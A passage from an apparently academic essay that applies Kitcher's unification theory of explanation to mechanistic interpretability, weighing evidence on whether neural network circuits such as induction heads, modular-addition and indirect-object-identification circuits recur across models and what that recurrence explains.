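Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a formal standard. They call a high-level account of a network's algorithm an interpretation, and any network that fits the account an implementation of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. Researchers can estimate this without knowing what either algorithm is:

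1. In each network, find components that make no difference to the behaviour.
2. Overwrite some of these components to make altered copies, on the assumption that the copies still use the same algorithm.
3. Take two copies of network 1 and one of network 2. Score 1 if the copies of network 1 are at least as similar to each other as the first of them is to the copy of network 2, and 0 otherwise. Similarity here means how well a linear formula converts one network's internal activity into the other's, and back.
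4. Do the same with the networks' roles reversed, repeat the procedure n times, and add up all the scores to get s.

The result, which they call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks use the same algorithm, each comparison should be close to a coin toss, so s/n and congruity should both be about 1. If copies always resemble their own network more than the other, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

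Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. They designed six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 small transformers of varying size and shape for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding networks. The measure therefore also reflected that some of the algorithms were more alike than others.

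They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a somewhat different one in the Pythia models. However, models in a family also share training data and much of their design, and either could make their activity similar. The test can't separate these effects from that of a shared circuit, because the models that share a circuit also belong to the same family. The experiment with hand-designed algorithms is better evidence, since those networks had the same algorithm in different architectures.

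In a third experiment, they compared ordinary text prediction in GPT-2 with the simpler task of naming a word's part of speech. Congruity averaged 0.48 over all tokens and was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, where grammar plausibly matters most. They hope such comparisons will let researchers apply what they learn from a simple task or a small model to a harder case.

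The argument pattern for indirect object identification counts both families as one mechanism, because it accepts any heads that detect a repeated name, while congruity counts them as separate mechanisms. The pattern's standard is enough to derive that a model prefers the unrepeated name. A congruity score can't replace that standard, because the score doesn't provide a description of a circuit to use as a premise. But it could justify applying a premise about a small model that researchers had studied to a larger one that they hadn't.

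### The level of description

Researchers who use congruity must still choose a level of description. Sun and Toneva explain that the level depends on which alterations researchers use to make the copies. They also prove that some choice is unavoidable. If any level is allowed, two networks with the same outputs always share an interpretation, because one can describe each as a single step from input to output. A third network could also run both circuits side by side and average their identical answers, and either circuit would then correctly describe part of it.

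They measure how loose an interpretation is by its *interpretive compression*, the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. If the interpretation is the circuit itself and only one way of matching the two is permitted, it has one implementation and no compression. If the interpretation mentions only inputs and outputs and any matching is permitted, every circuit with the right behaviour counts as an implementation and compression is greatest. These two cases correspond to the extremes of Kitcher's stringency.

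Compression also limits what similar activity can show. In simplified form, Sun and Toneva prove that

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + ε,

where D is the distance between the two interpretations' sets of implementations, κ₁ and κ₂ are their compressions, d is the difference in the networks' activity, and ε allows for differences in output and errors of approximation. If both interpretations are loose, κ₁ and κ₂ are large, and D can be large even when the activity matches perfectly.

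Kitcher had no numerical measure of stringency, so a measure of looseness would be useful to him. But the number depends on how researchers measure the distance between circuits and which ways of matching them they allow, so two teams could get different numbers for the same interpretation.

### Matching after a rotation

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. In Pythia-70M the list has 512 numbers. Suppose a layer reads the list x with weights W. If some rotation R turns x into Rx, a layer with the weights WRᵀ gets the same result as before, because

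(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx.

Two seeds could therefore perform the same calculation in different coordinates, and a researcher who compared them number by number would see no resemblance.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this on nine seeds of Pythia-70M and on small transformers trained to process sequences of brackets. A sparse autoencoder trained on one Pythia seed failed on the others, and in most layers its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activity. McCann then used a single batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned two seeds. After this rotation, the same autoencoder accounted for 85 to 99 per cent of the variation in activity. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

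This is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems, because in the small transformers the autoencoder accounted for 94 to 98 per cent of the variation in random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activity. Good reconstruction may therefore show little more than a match in the overall shape of the activity. A better test is whether a feature is active on the same text in both seeds. In Pythia, the average correlation was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. So the rotation makes the features match much better, but many still don't match.

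McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed and found that most of their feature directions matched closely without any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because if the coordinates differed by a random rotation, even the best matches should usually have a similarity below 0.2. The matching directions may have come from how the autoencoders were trained.

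McCann also compared the weights of four pairs of the small transformers, which were trained from different seeds but had almost identical outputs. To match the weights within each pair, McCann tried reordering the heads and neurons, rescaling the neurons and rotating the coordinates. The worst-matching set of weights in each pair had a mean squared difference of 0.26 to 0.30, far above the limit of 0.001 that McCann had set in advance. The effects of removing a component were only moderately correlated between the two networks in a pair, at 0.52 to 0.69.

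McCann concludes that features and circuits are universal up to a rotation. The evidence supports this better for overall activity than for circuits, because a circuit includes connections and the effects of components, and these did not match. Different coordinates are harmless to an argument pattern because its filling instructions can leave the coordinate system blank, as they do with the frequencies in modular addition. Differences in the effects of components matter more, because a premise about how much a head contributes in one seed may not be true in the next.

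### One network with many explanations

All these comparisons assume that each network has one mechanism to compare. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in networks small enough to search almost completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check that either only the first is 1 or only the second is.

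To test an algorithm, the team assigned its intermediate steps to groups of neurons, overwrote those neurons with their values for a different input, and checked whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. They found 159 assignments that passed perfectly, including some for each of the two algorithms just described. They also started with circuits and looked for ways to interpret them. With the rest of the network removed, 85 different circuits still computed XOR without error, and each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

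More capacity made the problem worse. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers alone. Language models have far more spare capacity than these networks but also far more tasks to learn, so it is unclear which effect would dominate. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

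This ambiguity makes chance matches between networks likely. The team counted 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR. Suppose two unrelated networks each pass the tests for ten of these, chosen at random. The probability that they share at least one is

1 − (46 × 45 × … × 37) / (56 × 55 × … × 47) ≈ 0.89.

A researcher who looked for a shared algorithm would probably find one, and could report it as universal. The ambiguity can also recur across networks. If every network trained on XOR passes the tests for both algorithms, one team could find the first algorithm in all of them and another team could find the second. Something like this happened with the networks trained to combine reorderings of cards, where one team found matrix multiplication and another found cosets.

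Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. One is to prefer the smallest circuit, but they see no good reason to reject an entirely different explanation because it involves one extra neuron. Another is to require an explanation to account for everything in the network, including a causal reason for each component it leaves out. A third is to accept several explanations as long as each is useful for prediction and control. Physicists already do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

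Another response, suggested by Kitcher's theory, is to choose the interpretation that belongs to the most unified account of all the networks. This would be reasonable only if unifying power could distinguish real explanations from empty ones, which philosophers have given reasons to doubt.

### Patterns that assume their conclusions

The single pattern "α, therefore α", where α can be any accepted sentence, yields every conclusion, but it has almost no stringency, so it is not much of a problem for Kitcher's theory. A narrower version is a bigger problem. For any good pattern, we can write a new one of the form "α, therefore α" in which α must be one of the original pattern's conclusions. The new pattern has the same conclusions and is at least as stringent. Doing this for every pattern in the explanatory store would give an equally unified set in which each fact explained only itself.

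Kitcher noticed this problem of *spurious unification* in 1981 and added a requirement. A pattern's unification is spurious if the pattern could yield any sentence once its filling instructions were relaxed to allow any expression of the right grammatical type in its blanks. This disqualifies "α, therefore α", because only the list of permitted fillings prevents it from yielding every sentence.

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that the requirement excludes both too much and too little. Someone asks why a rose is red and learns that John planted it and plants only red roses. This is a good explanation by ordinary logic, with the form "α; if α then β; therefore β". The requirement rejects that form because, with no restrictions on β, it could yield any sentence. But "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon" passes, because the pattern's fixed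 words prevent it from yielding most sentences. Anyone can therefore rebuild the set of self-explanations from patterns that satisfy the requirement.

Circuit explanations can be empty in the same way. If "the copying circuit" means whatever makes a network copy, then "N contains the copying circuit, therefore N copies" passes Kitcher's requirement, fits every network that copies, and explains nothing. Explanations that cite induction heads are at some risk of this, because researchers usually identify these heads by their prefix-matching score, which measures one of the conclusions of the induction pattern. If researchers have measured only that score in a model, they have observed the conclusion but assumed the premises about the earlier head.

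Gijsbers describes a solution by the philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert, who measure unification by how many facts remain underived, much as Friedman did. A self-explanation does not reduce that number. For circuits, this means a premise should yield conclusions beyond the observations that led researchers to accept it. The induction circuit can meet this standard, since it also implies that a model will make certain mistakes and that removing the earlier head will disrupt copying. The solution also gives Prasetya some support, because it makes the number of premises matter after all.

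Petkov (2015), in *Explanatory unification and conceptualization*, instead uses a theory's core concepts to distinguish explanatory from non-explanatory unification. This would be more helpful if interpretability research had settled its core concepts.

Kitcher's 1989 text deals with a related trick, in which someone disguises two patterns as one by joining them with "or". His example is "either under a spell, or not under a spell and made of sodium chloride", which would let a single pattern explain why salt dissolves by magic in some cases and by chemistry in others. He allows patterns to use only *projectable* terms, those for which examined cases support conclusions about new ones. A pattern that breaks this rule has to be split, and each part counts separately.

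A pattern for networks that use "the clock or the pizza" would therefore count as two patterns. The rule also gives a principled standard of sameness. Two circuits are the same mechanism, for a given purpose, if findings about one support conclusions about the other. A phrase such as "a component that records the previous token" is then acceptable only if findings about attention heads in that role tend to hold for short convolutions too. Mamba stores the record one position late, which suggests that some of these findings don't hold for short convolutions.

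### The obsessive unifier

The philosopher David Lewis asked what a theory like Kitcher's would imply if the world were not unified. A scientist who always chose the most unified account might then describe an order that did not exist. Kitcher called such a scientist the *obsessive unifier*. He replied in 1989 that there are no facts about basic mechanisms apart from the best unification that science reaches in the long run. He later added that scientists would recognise when no single pattern was true of every case.

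Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, doubts that Kitcher's criteria can rule out spurious unification. Roland puts "God willed that" in front of each premise of every argument pattern in science, and adds the premise that whatever God wills happens. The new patterns yield the same conclusions, are equal in number and are just as stringent. They may even seem more unified, because they all have the same outer form.

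Objecting that God contributes nothing to these explanations is circular, because Kitcher decides what contributes to an explanation by looking at the patterns that scientists accept, and the choice of patterns is what is in dispute. Roland argues that an appeal to simplicity is circular in the same way. Kitcher could also object that a derivation's premises must already be accepted beliefs, and that most scientists accept none about God's will. But he weakened this reply by allowing scientists to adopt new beliefs because they unify better.

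A similar wrapper would fit any circuit derivation. For a network N, one could put "N's weights encode the fact that" in front of every premise and add that whatever N's weights encode is true of N. Unrelated circuits would then seem to share a pattern, even though nobody would have learned anything about them.

A network may have thousands of valid interpretations, so a more realistic danger is that a researcher could choose for each network the interpretation that best matches the other networks. The result would look like universality whether or not the networks were alike.

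Roland's solution is to accept that the world has a causal order that doesn't depend on how well anyone's theories unify it. Scientists can then use causal evidence to identify the factors that matter. This suits neural networks well, because researchers can change a component and observe what happens. No such change would test the wrapper. But Kitcher would have to give up his claim that unification determines what causes what. Causal tests would not always be enough either, since all 159 of the assignments that Méloux and colleagues found had passed one.

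### Setting the standard in advance

The simplest way to avoid loosening a description to fit new networks is to write it down before examining them. Researchers would state what can replace each blank, how they will test each premise, and what result counts as failure. If a network failed, they could still propose a looser pattern, but they would have to test it on further networks.

A limit set in advance is useful only if a wrong account could fail to meet it. In McCann's study, the first small transformer missed the limit for matching behaviour by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported a near miss without changing the limit. But that network passed the other three tests automatically, because its own weights served as the account under test.

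To check for chance matches, researchers need control networks that are known to work differently, such as the ones Sun and Toneva made from their six algorithms. If a search finds a circuit in 95 per cent of ordinary networks and 90 per cent of controls that lack it, the recurrence is hardly evidence. Researchers should also report every rival interpretation that passes their tests and look for a change to the network whose effect the rivals predict differently. In the dispute over card reorderings, replacing the neurons' ReLU function with the absolute value was such a change.

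Two further precautions would make it harder to impose a match. Different people could interpret each network without seeing the results for the others, before comparing their accounts. They could also set aside some inputs and ablations while establishing the premises, then use the derivation to predict the results on those cases. Such predictions may be the most practical check in language models, because nobody can list all the rival interpretations.

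## What a shared circuit explains that a single-model analysis cannot

Even after researchers settle what counts as the same circuit, they need a reason to look for it in more than one network, because circuit analysis takes a lot of work and a careful study of a single network already explains a good deal.

### What researchers learn from one network

A researcher finds out how a network's output depends on its parts by ablating them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, count this as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, because knowing which parts produce a behaviour gives some idea of how to change it.

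Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a mistake made by CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this weakness. Researchers examining the network found neurons that respond both to images and to written words, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict. The paper's main example is the curve circuit in InceptionV1, which spans five early layers and about 50,000 weights, but whose algorithm can be described in a few sentences.

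These explanations answer the single-model question of why CLIP output "phone" rather than "apple", and they would be just as good if no other network worked the same way.

### Why filled shells matter

Kitcher argued that someone could know everything about the causes at work in particular cases and still not know which mechanism was fundamental. His example was the noble gases, such as helium, neon and argon, which hardly ever combine with other elements. Atoms form bonds by transferring or sharing electrons, and they do this when it helps to fill their outermost electron shells. The outermost shells of the noble gases are already full, so these gases have no opportunity to bond. (Chemists have made some compounds of xenon since 1962, so the rule has exceptions.)

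If we had a complete causal history of every occasion on which a noble gas came into contact with another substance and did not react, every history would include the gas's full electron shells. But the histories would also share many other facts, including the fact that no bonds formed. Kitcher saw nothing in the individual histories that made the shells crucial. Chemists know the shells are crucial because they have a general account of bonding, which also covers the elements that do react.

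He used this example to contrast two approaches to explanation. A *bottom up* approach starts with causes in particular cases and builds theories by combining these findings. A *top down* approach starts with what makes a theory explanatory, uses this to decide which mechanisms are fundamental, and only then identifies the causes in each case. His approach was top down, while most circuit research is bottom up.

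### Whether the argument carries over to circuits

The chemist in this example only records what happens, whereas an interpretability researcher can change the network. If a head is active every time a model copies a word, but removing it makes no difference to the copying, the researcher can rule it out. This doesn't require a general theory of networks, so the argument doesn't apply to the question of which parts of a network a particular output depends on.

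Comparing networks can help show which properties of a circuit's parts matter. A researcher who had studied only the first of Nanda and colleagues' addition networks could correctly report that its performance depended on its five frequencies. But the other four networks did the same task with different frequencies, so the particular frequencies don't explain why networks of this kind add correctly, though they help explain one network's exact scores.

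Comparing the seeds makes this obvious, but someone who had studied only the first network could also have found it out by noticing that the formula for the clock algorithm works at any frequency when the modulus is prime. Kitcher was right that separating the essential from the incidental requires a general account, but researchers can sometimes reach one without surveying many networks.

A survey may also be inadequate if all the networks in it behave alike. A hundred models that continue repeated sequences and contain the induction circuit probably have many other things in common, such as much of their training text. To find out which of these matters, researchers also need models that do *not* copy, just as chemists needed elements that do react. Olsson and colleagues used one-layer transformers for this comparison, and the models' predictions improved abruptly only when a change of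 architecture made induction possible. That result did more to show why the circuit matters than another hundred copying models would have.

### Confirming a finding and explaining a class

Recurrence can be useful in two ways. The first is confirmation, because finding a circuit again in another model makes it less likely that the circuit is a quirk of the first model's random initialisation or of the researchers' method. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend a similar check within a single model, in which researchers extract the circuit several times and keep only the connections that appear in most results.

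The second is to answer a question about a whole class of models. Kitcher illustrates such questions with a party trick in which someone winds a telephone cord around a pair of scissors in what looks like a knot, and a guest tries to remove the scissors. This is easy if the guest starts with a twist that isn't obvious, and impossible otherwise. A record of the guest's movements shows how the cord became more tangled on one attempt, while the topology of the cord explains why every attempt without the twist must fail. Similarly, a circuit shared by a hundred models can help explain why they all behave alike, rather than just list what happened inside each.

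A finding can be well confirmed without explaining anything about a class of networks. For example, the way attention developed during training in Trott's previous-token heads had an average correlation of 0.99 between networks of the same size trained from different seeds. The heads are therefore not an accident of one seed. But no one can derive a prediction about the next word just from where a head attends, so the finding doesn't explain any behaviour the 36 networks share. The number of networks also doesn't explain why the heads formed.

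Trott distinguishes *idiographic* research, which describes individual cases, from *nomothetic* research, which looks for general truths, and argues that interpretability is nomothetic. But a general truth can describe something without explaining it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare researchers who catalogue a model's features to a biologist who names every beetle species in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

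### The four cases compared

The earlier cases differ in how widely their patterns apply and in what researchers can derive from them. The last column of the table refers to the three questions: why one model behaves as it does, why many models behave alike, and why they all have the same mechanism.

| Case | Pattern | Range of models | Behaviour derived | Stringency | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
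| Curve detectors | One template of weights, rotated for each angle | Premises checked in InceptionV1 only; similar neurons seen in several other networks | Neurons' responses to curves, but not the network's output | High | Single-model, for neurons only |
| Induction heads | A previous-token head supplies an induction head | Transformers of many sizes, but the link between the heads checked in few | Continuing repeated sequences, including some mistakes | Fairly high | Single-model; many-models where the premises hold; part of shared-mechanism |
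| Modular addition | Two patterns, clock and pizza, with blanks for frequencies | Small networks that place numbers on circles | Every answer and, approximately, every score | High | Single-model and many-models |
| Indirect object identification | Heads detect a repeated name, turn attention away from it and copy the other name | GPT-2 small, CPM and several Pythia models | Preferring the unrepeated name | Moderate | Single-model; many-models in part |

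Modular addition gives the best answer to the many-models question, because two strict patterns yield nearly everything the networks do. However, these networks perform only that one task. Induction heads cover more varied models and texts. They are also the only case with a tested, if incomplete, training derivation, so they answer part of the shared-mechanism question. Curve detectors give the weakest answers, although they were one of the original examples of universality.

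The entry for indirect object identification may be too generous. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit extracted from one variant of a task also works on another variant in the same model. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant. In some other pairs neither did, including pairs of indirect object identification variants in all three models tested. Researchers may therefore have to restrict the pattern to certain kinds of sentence or write a separate pattern for each kind. However, the test compares sets of connections, and two sets that can't replace each other could still contain heads with the same roles.

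### Predicting a model that nobody has examined

If a circuit has appeared in every suitable network so far, researchers can predict that the next one will have it too. Kästner and Crook offer a theoretical reason to expect this. They cite the "contravariance principle" of the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, which implies that systems able to perform complex tasks efficiently should converge on similar ways of functioning. But Tigges and colleagues warned that harder tasks might allow more than one algorithm. Both could be right, since a complex task may rule out most solutions and still leave several.

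Some properties are safer to predict than others. One could use Trott's results to predict roughly when previous-token heads would appear in a new Pythia seed, but not in which layer. Wilam likewise treats universality as several separate questions. A new code model might well rank programming concepts much as the two models in that study did, but it would be hard to guess which layers would process them.

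Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a larger model's circuits from a smaller one's. They first scored the importance of each component of a Llama 3 model with a billion weights. They then learned a conversion to the components of a model with three billion:

ŝ = sW,

where s lists the small model's scores, W is the conversion and ŝ lists the predicted scores for the larger model. They fitted W on five tasks, predicted the circuit for a sixth, and measured how much of the larger model's behaviour the predicted circuit preserved, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

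Across six tasks, the predicted circuits scored 0.44 on average. Circuits from a direct analysis of the larger model scored 0.38, and a random conversion scored 0.25. Scrambling the small model's scores reduced the average to about 0.30, so the small model's circuits evidently contained useful information. Predictions were worse when the two models differed more in size, and much worse for the Qwen2.5 models. The researchers still had to examine the larger model to some extent, because they had to intervene on it to fit W. The prediction is also only a list of important components, which is not enough for a circuit derivation.

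### What a failed prediction teaches

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) took four kinds of attention head from the account of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and looked for heads with the same attention patterns in three other models. One of them, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Xu removed each kind of head and measured the change, in percentage points, in how often the model's top prediction was the correct name.

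| Heads removed | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most important kind of head was different in each model. Xu also tested three other tasks, and no two of the twelve combinations of task and model shared a most important kind of head that had a similar effect.

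These results refute the prediction that the same kind of head matters most in every model. They are weaker evidence against the argument pattern for indirect object identification, which concludes only that the model gives the unrepeated name a higher score than the repeated one. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE hardly changed its accuracy but reduced the average difference between the two scores from 3.95 to 0.95, much as the pattern would suggest. Removing the S-inhibition and name-mover heads together from Pythia reversed the preference, reducing the difference from 4.00 to −0.47. The rise in Pythia's accuracy without its name-mover heads is harder to reconcile with the pattern, because these heads are supposed to raise the correct name's score.

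Xu's set-up may also have been unusual. Xu reports that GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher probability only 57 per cent of the time, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 99.5 per cent for the same model. The discrepancy makes it hard to tell how far the three models depart from the original circuit.

When a valid derivation has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false, so researchers can use a failed prediction to find what is wrong. If a model doesn't behave as expected, they can test each premise about its heads in turn. If it behaves as expected but lacks the circuit, the circuit is not the only way to do the task, and they need another pattern. If the prediction concerned something the pattern never specified, such as which heads matter most, the pattern may not need to change. McCracken and colleagues blame much of the confusion about universality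 on comparisons that don't separate three levels, which they take from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical form that procedure takes.

A failure can also suggest a new generalisation. Previous-token heads were the most important heads in OLMoE on the other three tasks, and Xu proposes that circuits in mixture-of-experts models of this size are generally built on such heads. One model is very little evidence, but the proposal is testable. If it is right, the first line of a training derivation would have to state that the model is a mixture of experts.

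### Explanations that disunify

All this assumes that unification is worth having. Gijsbers argues that it isn't necessary for explanation, and that some good explanations make our beliefs less unified. Max Planck explained the spectrum of light from hot bodies by supposing that the energy of light comes in discrete packets, or quanta. This undid many connections that physicists had made using the wave theory of light, so almost nobody, including Planck, believed it at first. But anyone who accepted it had a good explanation of the spectrum.

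Gijsbers also rejects a requirement proposed by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, that the premises of an explanation should need explaining less than its conclusion does. In Schurz's example, you see your colleague Peter fall past your office window and learn that the fire brigade is testing a jumping sheet. This explains the fall, but it is no less surprising. By the rules of probability,

P(fall) ≥ P(fall | test) × P(test).

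If the test makes Peter's fall nearly certain, the fall must be at least about as probable as the test. Gijsbers concludes that people stop asking at this point because they have lost interest, not because they have reached something that needs no explanation. Circuit derivations, too, often explain a behaviour by something at least as puzzling. For example, the presence of 26 cooperating heads in GPT-2 small explains why the model answers "Mary", but it is no less puzzling than the answer.

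Gijsbers thinks unification matters only as a reason to believe an explanation's premises. If this is right, the recurrence of a circuit can confirm explanations but can't make them more explanatory.

The example of Planck counts more against Schurz than against Kitcher, because Schurz requires an explanation to make the whole body of belief more unified, while Kitcher compares different ways of systematising the *same* beliefs. Once physicists believe in quanta, the best systematisation of their beliefs will include Planck's derivation, even if their earlier beliefs were more unified. Kitcher and Gijsbers can therefore agree that the derivation explains the spectrum, but they disagree about why. Gijsbers thinks the connection between the quanta and the spectrum is enough, whatever else physicists believe.

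Circuits provide a similar case. Researchers would have a more unified account of copying if every model used the standard induction circuit. Finding that some heads in GPT-2 copy positions instead made the account less unified but explained how those heads work.

Interventionists, who hold that to explain something is to show how it would change if its causes were different, object for another reason. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward argue that the depth of an explanation depends on how many possible changes to the system its generalisation covers, not on how many other systems it applies to. A circuit found in only one model can therefore explain that model very well, because we can use it to predict what the model would do if someone removed an attention head or changed a name in the prompt. Finding the same circuit in a hundred other models would not make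 this explanation deeper.

### What universality still adds

Recurrence doesn't improve a correct explanation of a single network's answer. At most, it helps researchers notice that an explanation was wrong or included details that don't matter. An engineer who wants to stop one network from making a particular mistake may not need to know about other networks, and it would be odd to demand a universal circuit for this purpose. This fits the *explanatory pluralism* that Williams and colleagues defend, the view that different aims call for different models of the same thing.

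The claim is more plausible for the many-models question. Even there, it could be threatened by Gijsbers's assumption that anyone who can explain two facts separately can also explain their conjunction. On that assumption, a hundred separate circuit derivations would explain why all hundred models answer C. This might be the best available explanation if every model used a different circuit. But if they all use the same one, the list of derivations omits the important fact that the differences between the models don't affect the answer. Only a comparison between models, or a theory that covers all of them, can establish this.

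An interventionist can accept this point too. Changing the seed and retraining the network is an intervention on the training process. If the same circuit appears every time, researchers have learned that neither the circuit nor the behaviour depends on the seed. They would still need to find out which features of the architecture, the data or the learning rule matter.

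## Whether recurrence explains without a known cause

Researchers often know that a circuit recurs before they know why. Kitcher's criteria favour a pattern that covers many networks, but a pattern can cover many cases without explaining any of them. In circuit research, as elsewhere, a regularity can hold by accident, or a derivation can run from effects to causes.

### A club of bald men

Hempel required every explanation to contain a law of nature. It is a law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure, and this helps explain why a particular gas expanded. It might also be true that everyone on a certain school board is bald, but that would not explain why any of them is bald. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel never found a satisfactory way to distinguish laws from generalisations that just happen to be true. Kitcher instead defined laws in terms of explanation,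 as the general premises that appear in explanatory derivations, so the best unification determines which generalisations are laws.

Gijsbers argues that unification can pick out the wrong generalisations. Suppose a tornado has destroyed a town, and the only surviving record lists the inhabitants, their clubs and whether they were bald. The one strong correlation is that every member of the Rotary club was bald. The argument "X was a member, all members were bald, so X was bald" adds one pattern to the store and yields a conclusion for every member. If the club was large enough, the extra conclusions outweigh the extra pattern, and Kitcher has to accept that a member was bald because he belonged to the club. He cannot wait for better evidence to displace the pattern, because there will never be any.

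Kitcher's rule that patterns may use only projectable terms gives him some defence. Hardly anyone would infer from forty bald members that the forty-first was bald too. But that reluctance seems to come from what we already believe about the causes of baldness, whereas Kitcher wanted to derive causal beliefs from unification.

A training derivation can have the same defect as the argument about the club. If the only evidence that a set-up nearly always produces circuit C is a count of the networks that contain it, the derivation has almost the same form: "N belongs to this class, nearly all networks in the class contain C, so N very probably contains C".

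How much this matters depends on where the networks came from. Training new networks from fresh seeds is like enrolling strangers in the Rotary club by lot. If the new members reliably went bald and the people left out did not, we would conclude that membership causes baldness, even if we didn't know how. Finding the same circuit in downloaded models is like seeing from a list that the town's existing Rotarians are bald, which doesn't establish that membership is the cause. Counting how often a circuit recurs across seeds can therefore show that a regularity is no accident, as long as there are differently trained networks to compare, but it doesn't show how training produces the circuit.

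### Derivations that run backwards

Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argues that Kitcher's theory cannot account for the direction of explanation. The standard illustration is the solar system. Newton's law for a planet of mass m at position x is

m · d²x/dt² = F(x),

where F is the gravitational force. Replacing t with −t leaves the equation unchanged, because the sign cancels in the second derivative. An astronomer who knows the planets' masses, positions and velocities today can therefore calculate where they will be in a century. Someone with the same facts about the next century could calculate where they are now. The two kinds of derivation use the same laws and the same sorts of premises, and there are equally many of each. Yet most people think that the present positions explain the future ones, and not the reverse.

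One could reply that fundamental physics has no preferred direction of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this reply but points out that it is not Kitcher's, since he claimed his theory yields our ordinary causal judgements.

A backward derivation for circuits is easy to construct:

1. Network N gives outputs of kind B on inputs of kind I.
2. N belongs to class T.
3. Every network in T that gives outputs of kind B on inputs of kind I contains circuit C.
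4. N contains C.

Suppose T has a hundred members, and all of them show the behaviour and contain the circuit. The usual circuit derivation starts from a hundred facts about circuits and yields a hundred facts about behaviour, while the backward derivation starts from the facts about behaviour and yields the facts about circuits. The two can be equally specific about the circuit, the inputs and the outputs. Kitcher's rule for comparing sets of patterns does not rank them, because they share no conclusions.

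But the backward derivation is not an explanation, because the fact that a model continues repeated sequences is not why it has an induction circuit. Researchers can show the direction of explanation by intervening. Removing the circuit disrupts the behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour with a filter on the model's output leaves the circuit intact.

The backward pattern does worse when networks differ internally. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that recurrent networks with identical settings solved the same task in qualitatively different ways. These networks read a sequence one step at a time while updating an internal state. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports similar variety in networks trained to switch between rhythms. In such cases, one can still derive the behaviour from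 each mechanism, using several patterns, but can't derive the mechanism from the behaviour.

The more universal a circuit is, the harder it is to tell by Kitcher's criteria whether it explains the behaviour or the behaviour explains it. This is hardest when the two are perfectly correlated, which is the result an advocate of universality would most like to find.

### The origin of a flagpole

Kitcher's reply to the problem of direction is in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*. It rests on the pattern that derives an object's size from its origin and later history, which he calls *origin-and-development*. For a flagpole, a derivation might go as follows:

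1. The designer wanted a pole 10 metres tall, and the workshop followed the design.
2. The pole was therefore 10 metres tall when workers put it up.
3. Nothing since then has appreciably lengthened or shortened it.
4. The pole is 10 metres tall.

A pattern that derives objects' sizes from their shadows covers too few objects to replace this one. Kitcher therefore considered whether we could derive the size of anything from a disposition to cast a shadow under some condition. An unlit tower would cast one if someone lit it, a sheet of clear glass if someone coated it, and the lining of an embryo's gut if someone unrolled it and shone a light on it. Kitcher objected that these dispositions have little in common. To treat them as one property, we would have to join them with a long series of "or"s, which his rule about projectable terms forbids. He concluded that explanations trace less fundamental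 properties to more fundamental ones, and that the more fundamental properties are those we can appeal to more widely.

Gijsbers first objects that the explanatory store can use only what people know. If nobody recorded how an old pole was made, but someone measured its shadow, the shadow pattern yields a conclusion that the origin pattern can't. For the second, more serious objection, Gijsbers proposes an *end-and-regression* pattern, which derives an object's earlier state from its final state and the changes in between. Given complete information and laws that work equally well in both directions in time, this pattern covers as much as Kitcher's, and it doesn't need a long list of unrelated dispositions.

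The second objection has less force against a training derivation. In its simplest form, one step of training is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇L(θ_t),

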